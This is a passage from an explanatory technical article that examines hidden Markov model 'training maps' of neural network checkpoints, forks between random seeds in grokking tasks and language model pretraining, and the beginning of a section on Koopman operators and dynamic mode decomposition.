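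This does not necessarily contradict the high correlations that Michaelov and colleagues found, because correlation ignores some differences that divergence detects. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that both predict words by frequency, but with different levels of confidence, would have a correlation near 1 even though their probabilities differ.

Language models also lack the fixed endpoint of the image experiments, where a classifier that fits its training images must give each one its correct label. Many words can follow most pieces of text, and a small model may be unable to learn all the right probabilities. The models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but their predictions for rare words differed more at the end of training than at the start.

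## Hidden Markov models fitted to training metrics

A hidden Markov model (HMM) assigns each checkpoint a label, called its latent state, instead of a position as PCA and InPCA do. Hu and colleagues fitted HMMs to metrics computed from networks' weights, then drew diagrams, called training maps, of the states and the transitions that runs make between them.

### How a hidden Markov model works

An HMM with *K* states has a starting probability for each state, a table of transition probabilities and a description of the measurements in each state:

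$$p(s_t = k \mid s_{t-1} = j) = A_{jk}, \qquad z_t \mid (s_t = k) \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at checkpoint *t* and $z_t$ is the list of metrics measured there. $A_{jk}$ is the probability of moving from state *j* to state *k*. The measurements in state *k*, called its emissions, follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. The name "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one.

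Suppose a model has one metric and two states, with means of −1 and +1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a 10% chance of switching at each checkpoint. One checkpoint is known to be in the first state, and the next reading is 0.1. That reading is 2.2 times as likely in the second state as in the first, but staying in the first state is nine times as likely as switching. The odds of the second state are therefore 2.2 to 9, a probability of about 20%. The reading would have to exceed about 0.27 to make the second state more likely.

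Repeated evidence can overcome this resistance to switching. If the metric stays at 0.1, the probability of the second state rises to 44% at the next checkpoint and 65% at the one after. Later readings can also change the state probabilities at earlier checkpoints. If the first reading of 0.1 is followed by a reading of 1, the probability that the switch had already happened by the first of these two checkpoints rises from 20% to 69%.

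K-means clustering, a simpler way to group checkpoints, ignores their order, so it would immediately put the reading of 0.1 in the second group. A noisy metric near the midpoint could flip between groups many times, while an HMM would usually keep it in one state.

### The 14 metrics

Hu and colleagues' 14 metrics fall into five groups:

| Property | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Size of the weights | L1 norm, L2 norm |
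| Sparsity | ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm |
| Distribution of the weights | mean, median, variance |
| Distribution of the biases | mean, median, variance |
| Effect of the layers | trace, largest singular value, ratio of the trace to the largest singular value, mean and variance of the singular values |

The L1 norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Biases are constants that a network adds to its units' inputs. A weight matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. Hu and colleagues averaged the norms over the weight matrices to make networks of different depths comparable. They left out embeddings and layer normalization because they were mainly interested in changes to the function the network computes.

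Twelve of the 14 metrics stay the same if two units in a layer swap places, which makes them suitable for comparing random seeds. The trace and the ratio that includes it can change, because the swap can move different weights onto a matrix's diagonal.

Next, Hu and colleagues standardized each metric within each run by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from at most the first 1,000 checkpoints. Without this step, metrics with large values would dominate the fit. But standardizing removes differences in scale. If one run's L2 norm rises steadily from 10 to 20 and another's from 10 to 11, the two standardized curves are identical. The HMM is therefore fitted to the shapes of the curves, and a metric that barely changes counts as much as one that doubles.

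### Fitting with Baum-Welch

For most tasks, Hu and colleagues trained 40 networks with different seeds and set aside 20% of the runs for validation. They fitted a single HMM to the remaining runs, so a given state means the same thing in every run.

The fitting problem is circular. Anyone who knew each checkpoint's state could easily calculate the states' means and the transition probabilities, and anyone who knew those could work out the likely states. The Baum-Welch algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two calculations:

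1. Using the current means, covariances and transition probabilities, calculate the probability of each state at each checkpoint and of each transition between neighboring checkpoints.
2. Using those probabilities as weights, recalculate the means, covariances and transition probabilities.

A checkpoint with a 20% probability of being in the second state, for example, counts as a fifth of a checkpoint in that state's new mean. As Gundersen (2020) explains in *Inference for Hidden Markov Models*, the algorithm uses the forward-backward procedure to do the first calculation efficiently. The forward pass uses the readings up to each checkpoint, and the backward pass uses the later ones.

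Each round fits the data at least as well as the one before, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Different initial guesses can therefore produce different states. *Preliminary analysis of Sus scrofa movement using Hidden Markov Models and Networks* (2025) checked for this by fitting a type of HMM to pigs' movements 20 times from different random starts. It compared the results with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two labelings group the time points identically and averages 0 for random labels. The median index was above 0.75 for most of the animals. The same check would show whether the states in a training map depend on the initial guess.

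### Choosing the number of states

Baum-Welch needs to know the number of states in advance. Adding states almost always improves the fit to the training runs, so Hu and colleagues chose the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on the validation runs:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = p \log n - 2\log \mathcal{L}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters in the HMM, $n$ is the number of checkpoints and $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability density that the HMM assigns to the measurements. The first term penalizes complexity.

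With 14 metrics and full covariance matrices, going from five states to six adds 130 parameters. If the validation set has eight runs of 1,000 checkpoints each, the sixth state lowers the BIC if it makes each checkpoint's measurements about 8% more probable on average. This improvement is small, and the required improvement shrinks as the number of checkpoints grows. The number of states with the lowest BIC therefore describes the data efficiently, but it may not match the number of stages in learning.

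The choice of metrics also affects the number of states. For a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the BIC chose five states with all 14 metrics but ten with the L2 norm alone. For a two-layer network trained on the MNIST digits, it chose six with all 14 and 11 with the L2 norm alone. One reason is that the BIC penalizes extra parameters, and each state needs far fewer of them with a single metric, where a sixth state adds only 13. K-means used 16 groups on both tasks, the most that Hu and colleagues allowed.

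The exact penalty for extra parameters may matter less. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tried hidden Markov models with up to 20 states for a set of language models. Five states scored best under both the BIC and the Akaike information criterion, which has a smaller penalty.

### Drawing and labeling the map

A fitted HMM can allow a transition between any two states. Hu and colleagues found the sequence of states for each run and deleted the transitions that no run had made. The remaining states and transitions form the training map.

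To describe a transition from state *j* to state *k*, they calculated the difference between the two states' means, $\mu_k - \mu_j$. They then ranked the metrics by how strongly a small change in each would affect the log probability of the new state:

$$\left|\frac{\partial \log p(s_t = k \mid z_{1:t})}{\partial z_t}\right| = \left|\Sigma_k^{-1}(\mu_k - z_t) - \sum_h p(s_t = h \mid z_{1:t})\,\Sigma_h^{-1}(\mu_h - z_t)\right|$$

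They averaged this quantity over the runs and reported the top three metrics for each transition. An earlier version of the paper used a different calculation, which they replaced after Nguyen Hung Quang told them of a significant error.

In the two-state example, the derivative for the second state is 8 times the probability of the first state. At a reading of 0.1, the derivative is 6.4, so raising the reading by 0.01 increases the probability of the second state from 19.8% to 21.1%. The derivative falls toward zero as that probability approaches 100%. The ranking is therefore most informative at checkpoints where the state is still uncertain, and a sudden transition may leave no such checkpoints.

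A high rank means that a metric helps distinguish the states, not that the metric caused the transition or that the network's behavior changed.

### Steady change also produces states

The HMM models the measurements in each state as scatter around a fixed mean. This fits a steadily rising metric poorly, and the simplest way to improve the fit is to split the rise into short pieces.

Suppose a metric rises in a perfectly straight line over 1,000 checkpoints, so there are no stages. Dividing the line into *K* equal pieces, one per state, reduces the standard deviation within each piece to 1/*K* of the total, which raises the log-likelihood by about 1,000 log *K*. Each extra state also adds parameters, which BIC penalizes, and another unlikely switch, which lowers the likelihood. BIC is lowest at about 11 states, visited in sequence. Noise would reduce this number, and more checkpoints would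 increase it.

The map for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 looks much like a steady rise. All 40 runs passed through the same five states in the same order, with slightly different amounts of time in each. Hu and colleagues report these changes in the top three metrics, in standard deviations:

| Transition | Changes in the top three metrics |
|---|---|
| First to second state | 0.62, 0.56, 0.70 |
| Second to third | 0.75, 0.76, 0.76 |
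| Third to fourth | 0.80, 0.82, 0.77 |
| Fourth to fifth | 0.72, 0.75, 0.81 |

If a standardized metric rises in a straight line, dividing it into five equal pieces gives means 0.69 apart. The changes in the table are all fairly close to their average of 0.74. The L1 and L2 norms also rose at every transition. Hu and colleagues describe the learning dynamics as smooth, so the five states are best read as portions of a gradual process.

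The MNIST network, which had 800 hidden units, gave a similar result. All 40 runs followed a single path through six states, and the metrics again changed in a consistent direction. The same may happen in language models. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted five-state HMMs to Pythia models. The smallest model changed state at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000 of 143,000, so its last four states were almost equal in length.

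A state map in which every run follows the same path shows that the runs' metrics changed in a similar way, but not that learning has separate stages. The shared order of the states is weak evidence of stages, because any run whose metrics rise steadily from low to high has to pass through the states in between. Maps in which runs take different paths are more informative about differences between seeds.

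One way to test whether a boundary between states marks a real break in training is to refit the model with a different number of states. If the metrics follow a straight line, a five-state model would place boundaries at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of training, and a six-state model would place them at about 17%, 33%, 50%, 67% and 83%. A boundary at a real break should stay roughly where it was.

The state boundaries can also be compared with data the HMM did not use. The ICLR blog post *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* fitted an HMM to the weight metrics of a small transformer learning addition modulo 113, a task that produces grokking. The HMM's three states roughly matched the periods in which the network memorized its training data, began to generalize and converged. Because the HMM was not fitted to the loss, this match is better evidence of real stages than the number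 of states is, though it comes from one run.

### The Markov assumption

The Markov assumption also fits poorly with single-file maps. If a run has a 1% chance of leaving a state at each checkpoint, it stays for 100 checkpoints on average, but 10% of visits last 10 checkpoints or fewer and 13% last more than 200. The CIFAR-100 runs differed only slightly in how long they spent in each state, so runs simulated from their HMM would vary much more than the real ones. The transition probabilities are per checkpoint rather than per training step, so uneven spacing between checkpoints changes their meaning.

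Training is close to a Markov process, because the next set of weights depends only on the current weights, the optimizer's stored values, the learning rate and the next batch. An HMM state label leaves out almost all of this information, and the omitted part may affect what happens next. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) reports that, in 13 training runs of small language models, checkpoints with similar loss or accuracy could be followed by different changes in the models' abilities, and some abilities declined and later recovered. The experiment tested single metrics rather than HMM states, but two checkpoints with the same state label could differ in the same way.

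Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a model with weaker assumptions might capture more about training. They also say that their HMMs generally predict the next set of metrics. These objections could still hold, because metrics usually change little between neighboring checkpoints, so a label for the current level already predicts the next level fairly well.

### Metrics of weights and the number of runs

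Most layers in ResNet-18 feed into batch normalization, which rescales signals to a standard size. Doubling all the weights in such a layer doubles its L2 norm and its singular values but has almost no effect on the network's outputs. All the top-ranked metrics in the CIFAR-100 map depend on the scale of the weights, so the map may partly reflect growth in the weights that had no direct effect on the network's predictions. Recording the outputs on a fixed set of inputs during training would show whether the predictions also changed.

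Hu and colleagues recommend using a variety of metrics and suggest looking for methods that do not require choosing them by hand. Many of the current metrics overlap. For example, the squared L2 norm of a single matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values, so agreement between these metrics is not independent confirmation of a state.

A reliable map also needs many runs. If none of 40 runs takes a particular route, the route's true frequency could still be as high as 7% (at 95% confidence). If none of five runs takes it, the frequency could be as high as 45%. Hu and colleagues note that training many seeds may not be feasible for very large models, and propose testing whether an HMM fitted to one size or architecture can describe another.

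### Models that allow change within a state

An autoregressive HMM avoids cutting a steady rise into pieces by giving each state a rule for change instead of a fixed mean:

$$z_t = B_k z_{t-1} + c_k + \text{noise}$$

For a single metric, setting $B_k = 1$ and $c_k = 0.01$ describes a steady rise of 0.01 per checkpoint, so a straight line needs only one state. A new state is useful when the rate changes, which is much closer to the idea of a stage. Hu and colleagues suggest this model for future work. Researchers already use it to divide videos of animal behavior into segments, but applications to neural network training are hard to find.

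Switching linear dynamical systems are similar, but apply the rules to hidden continuous quantities instead of the measurements. In the standard version, the chance of switching does not depend on those quantities. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) removed this restriction and gave neurons and basketball teams as examples of systems such models can describe. In training, this kind of model could represent a stage that ends when the weight norm reaches a certain level, whereas an ordinary HMM would treat the timing as random.

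Researchers have applied a simpler autoregressive model to training. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, predict the loss on one test example from its previous value and the current batch $b_t$:

$$L_t = \alpha(b_t)\,L_{t-1} + \beta(b_t)$$

Each training example contributes to α and β, and Guu and colleagues estimate these contributions from earlier runs. If two batches each have α = 0.5 and β = 0, they reduce a loss of 100 first to 50 and then to 25. The second batch reduces the loss by less because the model has already learned some of the same material from the first. When Guu and colleagues fine-tuned language models, this method predicted the loss with 75% less squared error than existing methods for tracing the influence of training data. It has no latent states, so it does not divide training into stages, but it can predict the loss if the data came in a different order.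 It needs two parameters per training example for each test example.

Change-point detection also divides training into segments, but it doesn't model the transition probabilities between them. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* applies it to the gap between a language model's scores for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The algorithm repeatedly splits the series of checkpoints at the point that most improves the fit, and the first split marks when the gap begins to open. Unlike a hidden Markov model with a preset number of states, this method can find no significant change. But if it models each segment as a constant level, it will also divide a steady rise into pieces.

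## Forks and detours between random seeds

Hu and colleagues compared training runs that had the same settings but different random seeds. They checked whether the runs took different routes through a training map, and whether some routes went with slower learning.

### What counts as a fork or a detour

Hu and colleagues mark a map as forking unless it is linear, with every run passing through the same states in the same order. They call a state a detour state if it meets two conditions:

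- Some runs converge without visiting it.
- It has a positive coefficient in a linear regression that predicts a run's convergence time from the share of its checkpoints in each state.

The first condition makes the state optional, and the second links it to slower learning. In the first version of the paper, Hu and colleagues required only that some runs not visit the state. Under that wording, a state could look optional just because a run that never learned the task didn't visit it.

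The convergence time is the first moment when validation accuracy passes a threshold slightly below the best accuracy for the task, such as 97% for MNIST or 60% for CIFAR-100. The regression uses only the share of checkpoints in each state and ignores the order of the states. A run with 100 of its 1,000 checkpoints in state 2 has a share of 0.1 for that state, whether those checkpoints came early or late.

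### Routes through two grokking tasks

The clearest fork appeared in modular addition. Hu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 3,831 of the 12,769 possible sums as training data. All 40 runs began in state 1, where they memorized the training data, and reached a low loss in state 3. They left state 1 in three different directions:

| Path | Runs with this first transition | L2 norm along the path, relative to state 1 | Mean convergence epoch |
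|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 3 | 2 | −1.68 | 1,810 ± 72 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 34 | −0.59, then −1.68 | 2,950 ± 104 |
| 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | 4 | −2.08, then −0.59, then −1.68 | 5,450 ± 313 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that learning is fastest when the weight norm drops by a "just-right" amount immediately after memorization. It dropped by 1.68 standard deviations on the fast path, compared with 0.59 or 2.08 on the slower ones.

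Every path ends in state 3, so the total drop is always 1.68, but the paths differ in their intermediate states. A run whose norm falls slowly produces many checkpoints near −0.59, which the hidden Markov model labels state 2. A run whose norm falls quickly may produce too few of these checkpoints to receive that label. Skipping state 2 could therefore be a result of fast learning rather than its cause.

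The path through state 5 is harder to explain by speed alone. On that path, the norm falls below its level in state 3, rises by 1.49 and then falls again by 1.09. These figures are differences between state averages, and each run's metrics are scaled by that run's own variation, so they do not measure how much any particular network's weights shrank.

The word "detour" is also slightly misleading, since at least 34 of the 40 runs visited state 2. Only two runs took the fast path, so its true frequency could be anywhere from about 1% to 17% (at 95% confidence).

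The other grokking task was sparse parities, in which a small network has to find the three relevant bits in a list of 40. The 2023 workshop poster for *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, by Hu, Chen and colleagues, reports how many runs took each route. From state 2, 39 of the 40 runs went to state 0, where the L2 norm was 0.11 standard deviations higher, and then to state 5. The other run went straight to state 5, where the norm was 0.19 standard deviations lower than in state 2, and learned faster. State 0 meets the definition of a detour state, but the evidence that it is optional comes from that one run, as does the evidence that an early fall in the norm goes with faster learning on this task.

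### Adding and removing forks

All 40 runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 followed the same path. Hu and colleagues suspected that the training setup, rather than the data, explained the difference from the grokking tasks. They tested this by making the image classifier less stable and the modular addition network more stable.

For the image classifier, they removed batch normalization and the residual connections (the shortcuts between layers). They then trained 40 new runs and fitted a new hidden Markov model. The new map forked as runs left their initial state:

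| First route | Runs using the transition | Change in average singular value | Mean convergence step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 2 | 29 | −0.17 | 3,530 ± 460 |
| 3 → 1 | 12 | +0.67 | 7,260 ± 3,010 |

The runs add up to 41 because a run could go to state 1, return to state 3 and then go to state 2. Some networks made no progress for many updates before they began to generalize. The modified networks were also less accurate, so Hu and colleagues lowered the convergence threshold from 60% to 40%. The convergence times of the original and modified networks are therefore not directly comparable, but the lower threshold does not affect the contrast between the two routes.

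For modular addition, adding layer normalization, which the original setup lacked, and changing an optimization setting made the networks converge about 30 times faster. The map became a line of three states. The networks still memorized the data before generalizing, but the long delay between the two mostly disappeared.

Hu and colleagues are inconsistent about which optimization setting they changed. In the main text and the list of settings, they report reducing the batch size from 2,048 to 256, but in a figure caption they mention a lower learning rate instead. The batch size is more likely to be correct, because the list gives exact values and the discussion of the results also refers to smaller batches. The first version of the paper has the same mismatch.

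The "30 times faster" figure depends on whether training is measured in epochs or updates, because the batch sizes differed. With 3,831 training examples, an epoch contains two updates at a batch size of 2,048 but 15 at a batch size of 256. If the speedup is in epochs, like the convergence times for the original setup, the stabilized networks needed about a quarter as many updates. They also had more weight decay per epoch. At the listed settings, the optimizer shrinks the weights by 0.1% at every update, or about 0.2% per epoch with large batches and 1.5% with small ones. Weight decay can speed up grokking, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra decay rather than from layer normalization.

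### Predicting convergence time

Hu and colleagues ran the regression on all six sets of runs. They also measured trajectory dissimilarity, the average Wasserstein distance between two runs' shares. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, needed to turn one run's shares into the other's. If one run spends 30% of its time in the first of two states, another spends 50%, and the states are one unit apart, the distance is 0.2.

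| Task | Map | R² | p-value | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | forked | 0.977 | < 0.001 | 0.496 |
| Sparse parities | forked | 0.961 | < 0.001 | 0.183 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilized | forked | 0.905 | < 0.001 | 0.806 |
| Modular addition, stabilized | linear | 0.514 | < 0.001 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-100 | linear | 0.094 | 0.469 | 0.028 |
| MNIST | linear | 0.049 | 0.611 | 0.063 |

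The forked maps have the highest dissimilarity and the best predictions. However, dissimilarity depends only on the shares, so two runs that visit the same states in a different order can have a dissimilarity of zero. The formula also doesn't define the distance between two states. If the distance is the difference between their arbitrary numbers, renumbering the states would change the result.

The low *R*² values are what chance alone would produce. With 40 runs, a regression on unrelated numbers has an average *R*² of 0.10 for five states and 0.13 for six. The shares therefore contain no detectable information about convergence time for CIFAR-100 or MNIST.

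The high values are harder to interpret because the shares cover the whole recorded run, including the time after convergence. Suppose a researcher records every run for 10,000 epochs, and each run enters a final state *F* at the moment it converges, at epoch τ. The share of the final state is then

$$\hat{P}(F) = \frac{10{,}000 - \tau}{10{,}000}$$

A run that converges at epoch 2,000 has a share of 0.8, and one that converges at epoch 5,000 has a share of 0.5. The regression can recover τ exactly from this share, so *R*² is 1 even if every run took the same route. Real runs don't switch states at exactly the moment of convergence, but in modular addition the loss becomes low in state 3, so they closely resemble this example.

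Hu and colleagues fairly describe their regression as relating convergence to the latent states, not forecasting it from earlier steps. But an *R*² of 0.977 is still weak evidence that the route matters. In sparse parities, for example, 39 of the 40 runs took the same route out of state 2, so that fork can separate only one run from the others. Unless that run accounts for most of the variation in convergence time, the *R*² of 0.961 for this task must come mainly from how long the runs stayed in each state.

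The coefficients have the same problem. State numbers are unrelated across the columns of this table:

| State | Modular addition | Sparse parities | CIFAR-100, destabilized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | 0.77 (detour) | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 1.20 (detour) |
| 2 | 1.19 (detour) | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.95 (detour) | 1.13 | none |

In modular addition, state 1 has a slightly larger coefficient than the detour state 5, although every run starts in state 1. In the destabilized image classifier, the initial state has the largest coefficient. This is expected from the built-in relationship, since any state that runs occupy before convergence will tend to have a large coefficient. All five coefficients for the image classifier are positive, so the second condition for a detour state does not rule out any of its states.

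The signs of the coefficients may not be meaningful. A run's shares always add up to 1, so if the regression includes a constant term, adding 1 to every coefficient and subtracting 1 from the constant leaves the predictions unchanged. In that case, only the differences between coefficients are meaningful.

The first transition out of the memorization state gives better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how long a run stays in its final state. The mean convergence epochs for the three transitions in modular addition are far apart. The first transition alone accounts for about 97% of the variance in convergence time if the ranges given with the means are standard deviations, and about 66% if they are standard errors. The association is strong either way, but the four slowest runs account for 82% of the variation between the groups.

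Even this is not a true forecast, because the state labels come from a model fitted to complete runs. A stronger test would be to fit the model to one set of runs, label new runs using only checkpoints from before any of them converged, and predict when each one converges.

### Whether detours slow learning down

Hu and colleagues interpret detour states as a cause of delay and write that runs can generalize sooner by avoiding them. They also conjecture that grokking results from a sharp loss landscape, where small changes in the weights can greatly change the loss. Earlier research had found that normalization layers and residual connections smooth the landscape and that small batches lead to flatter minima. The interventions fit the conjecture, since removing such features produced a fork and adding them eliminated one.

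The interventions are good evidence that sensitivity to the random seed depends on the training setup and not just on the task. Each comparison used 40 runs per setup, and the effects were large. In the first version of their paper, Hu and colleagues concluded that the data and the training choices both cause grokking. The interventions led them to make a more careful claim in the final version, that training choices can "amplify or minimize" it.

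The same experiments do not show that visiting a detour state slows a network down. Each intervention changed two things at once, so it is unclear whether normalization, residual connections or batch size mattered most. Training networks with each change separately would show this. More importantly, both interventions changed the whole training process, so the fork and the variation in speed could both be effects of that change. For example, an unlucky set of starting weights might both delay learning and produce unusual weight norms.

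A direct test would keep the setup fixed and push some runs away from the detour state. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment that comes close, in which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023) removed the delay in grokking by keeping the weight norm within a fixed limit during training. Liu and colleagues also caused grokking on other datasets by choosing an unfavorable norm. These results support a causal role for the norm, but a detour state is a combination of 14 metrics, and the experiment did not involve the routes in these maps.

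Another useful experiment would be to copy a network shortly before the fork and train the copies on differently ordered data. If all the copies took the same route, the network's weights would already have determined it. If they took different routes, data order would matter too. The original experiments cannot separate these influences because they compare only complete runs.

### Forks in language model pretraining

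Forks also appear when language models are pretrained, but they seem uncommon and do not always affect performance. Hu and colleagues found one in the MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained with the same settings and different seeds. From state 2, two of the five runs went to state 0, where the average weight was higher, and three went to state 3, where it was lower. (One figure caption reverses these directions, but the main text and the figures on their poster match the description here.) The average weights of all five runs later converged to about 0.000037.

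The training loss fell at about the same rate in every run, so this fork was not a detour in the sense of slower learning. The MultiBERTs differ in gender bias and in how well they adapt to new tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that the routes may be related to such differences, but they did not test this. The map is also based on very little data. Each run has only 28 intermediate checkpoints, according to van der Wal and colleagues. Across the five runs, that leaves an average of 28 checkpoints per state to estimate the 119 numbers that describe each state's means and covariances.

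The PolyPythias provide a larger test, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a separate five-state model for each size, standardizing the metrics across seeds rather than within each run, as Hu and colleagues had done. They found linear maps for 48 of the 50 runs. The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, with 410 million weights.

Van der Wal and colleagues use "fork" more narrowly than Hu and colleagues, to mean a return to an earlier state. Both exceptional runs entered state 2 early and never made the usual transition to state 3. Instead, they moved to state 4 as the variance of their singular values rose by 1.71 standard deviations. They later returned to state 0 as that variance fell by 2.99 standard deviations. Their accuracy dropped sharply at about the time of the later transitions.

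These two runs were also the only ones with sudden spikes in the training loss. When van der Wal and colleagues compared final accuracy on four tasks, only these two were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. The loss, the accuracy and the map all agree, which is good evidence that these forks reflect a real failure of training. A researcher could also have found the failing runs from the loss or accuracy, without a map.

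To see what else the maps reveal, van der Wal and colleagues used the number of checkpoints in each state to predict a run's final accuracy. The table also gives the average steps of the first and last transitions, excluding the two exceptional runs:

| Weights | *R*² for final accuracy | First transition | Last transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.75 | 5,000 ± 700 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31 million | 0.64 | 7,000 ± 700 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
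| 70 million | 0.41 | 6,000 ± 600 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160 million | 0.03 | 2,000 ± 0 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 0.99 | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

With only ten runs and five states, a regression on unrelated numbers would have an average *R*² of 0.44, and *R*² would need to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the largest model's *R*² exceeds that. The timing of its first transition also varied far more between seeds than at other sizes, even without the two exceptional runs. Van der Wal and colleagues don't explain why.

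The *R*² of 0.99 depends heavily on one run. Van der Wal and colleagues list ten regression coefficients for the largest model, one per seed, but a regression on five states should have one coefficient per state. The ten numbers are probably predicted accuracies, because they add up to zero and have almost exactly the variance that predicted scores would have. In that case, seed 4 has a score of −2.80, seed 3 has −0.57 and the others are between 0.29 and 0.49, so seed 4 accounts for 82% of the squared variation. The regression shows that the map can pick out a run that failed badly, but not that it can rank ordinary runs.

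Van der Wal and colleagues also identified the failure using hidden Markov models fitted to smaller models. They labeled the checkpoints of the largest model with the hidden Markov model from each of the four smaller sizes. *R*² was 0.96 or 0.97 for three of them and 0.18 for the smallest. This is encouraging for anyone who cannot afford many runs of a large model, although the result again depends mainly on recognizing the exceptional seeds.

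Early warning was less successful. Both exceptional runs left the usual path long before their accuracy dropped, which suggests that a map could help someone stop a bad run early. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least the first 120,000 of each run's 143,000 steps to make a reliable prediction, and stopping a run at that point would save at most 16% of its training.

Models related by a linear map can still behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions from models with different seeds, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, possibly because the models gave the same wrong answers, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The runs therefore continued to disagree on many questions while following the same sequence of states.

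### Changing the order of the data

Random seeds usually change the order of the training data only by shuffling it, but Elgaar and Amiri made much larger changes. They trained Pythia models on the same text sequences in random order and in three sorted orders: by the age at which people typically learn the words, by how common the words are, and by the variety of verbs. They then fitted one five-state model to runs of the 14-million-weight network under all four orders, with three seeds for each.

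Runs with all four data orders passed through the same sequence of states but spent different amounts of time in each. Runs on data sorted by word frequency spent longer in one of the middle states, while runs on data sorted by the age at which people learn the words, or by verb variety, spent longer in a later one. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that sorting the data changes how long a model stays in each phase without creating new phases.

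As with other linear maps, the shared sequence is weak evidence because steadily changing metrics would produce it anyway. The differences in time are more informative, but their cause is unclear. For example, sorting by word frequency also moved much of the computer code to the start of training, and Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the text's difficulty from that of its source.

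Elgaar and Amiri also measured how unevenly the singular values of the output layer were distributed. A concentrated distribution can indicate that a small model has reached the limits of its capacity. In models with up to 160 million weights, this unevenness rose sharply late in training under random order, but not under the three sorted orders. The five-state map has no separate state or route for this rise, perhaps because its metrics average over many layers.

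The models' abilities also differed. On a test of grammar with phrases such as "at most", the 14-million-weight model reached 61.9% accuracy after training in random order, but only 26.3% after training in order of learning age. On a test of questions formed with words such as "what", sorting by verb variety gave 54.6%, against 42.4% for random order. Individual scores can be noisy, and the advantage on the second test disappeared at 410 million weights. Still, gaps of 12 to 36 percentage points are large for models whose training followed the same path on the map.

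## Linear models of training: the Koopman operator

A training map labels checkpoints and assigns a probability to each transition. A linear model instead predicts the measurements at the next checkpoint by multiplying the current ones by a fixed matrix. Neural network training is highly nonlinear, but in 1931 the mathematician Bernard Koopman showed that any rule of motion becomes linear if one follows functions of a system's state instead of the state itself. Researchers have used this idea to forecast weights, hoping to skip part of training, and to judge whether two networks train in the same way.

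### A linear description of a nonlinear process

Let *T* be the update map, which turns the current weights into the weights one step later. For gradient descent, *T*(*w*) = *w* − η∇*L*(*w*). An observable is any function *f* that turns the weights into a number, such as the loss, the norm or the value of one weight. The Koopman operator *U* turns each observable into its value one step later:

$$(Uf)(w) = f(T(w))$$

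*U* is linear even if *T* is not. For any observables *f* and *g* and any numbers *a* and *b*,

$$U(af + bg)(w) = a\,f(T(w)) + b\,g(T(w)) = a\,(Uf)(w) + b\,(Ug)(w)$$

There are, however, infinitely many observables, so *U* acts on an infinite-dimensional space. A practical model can use only finitely many of them.

The most useful observables are eigenfunctions, which *U* multiplies by a number λ, the eigenvalue. After *t* steps, such an observable is λ*ᵗ* times its starting value. For example, suppose gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 minimizes the quadratic loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + 5w_2^2)$, which has curvatures 1 and 5. Each step multiplies $w_1$ by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 and $w_2$ by 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. After ten steps, 35% of the error in $w_1$ remains, but only 0.1% of the error in $w_2$.

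The two weights are therefore eigenfunctions with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Their products are also eigenfunctions: $w_1^2$ has eigenvalue 0.81, because $(0.9w_1)^2 = 0.81w_1^2$, and $w_1w_2$ has eigenvalue 0.45. The loss is a weighted sum of $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$, so it falls as a sum of two exponentials, which shrink by factors of 0.81 and 0.25 per step.

In the bowl, *T* is already linear. The earlier example of an ability that needs two components is nonlinear, since its strength *p* follows an S-curve with *dp*/*dt* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). But the ratio (1 − *p*)/*p* shrinks to 13.5% of its value in every unit of time, so this one observable turns the S-curve into a simple exponential decay. The right observable is easy to find here from the equation for *p*, but nobody knows what it is for a real network.

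### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the standard way to estimate a finite piece of the Koopman operator from data. It needs only a recording of the run:

1. Save *n* snapshots of the weights, or of other observables, at equal intervals. Put the first *n* − 1 in the columns of a matrix *Z* and the last *n* − 1 in *Z*′, so that each column of *Z*′ comes one interval after the same column of *Z*.
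2. Use least squares to find the matrix *A* that makes *AZ* as close as possible to *Z*′. The solution is $A = Z'Z^{+}$, where $Z^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of *Z*.
3. Calculate the eigenvectors $\phi_k$ of *A*, called modes, and their eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. Each mode is a pattern of weights that changes at a single rate.
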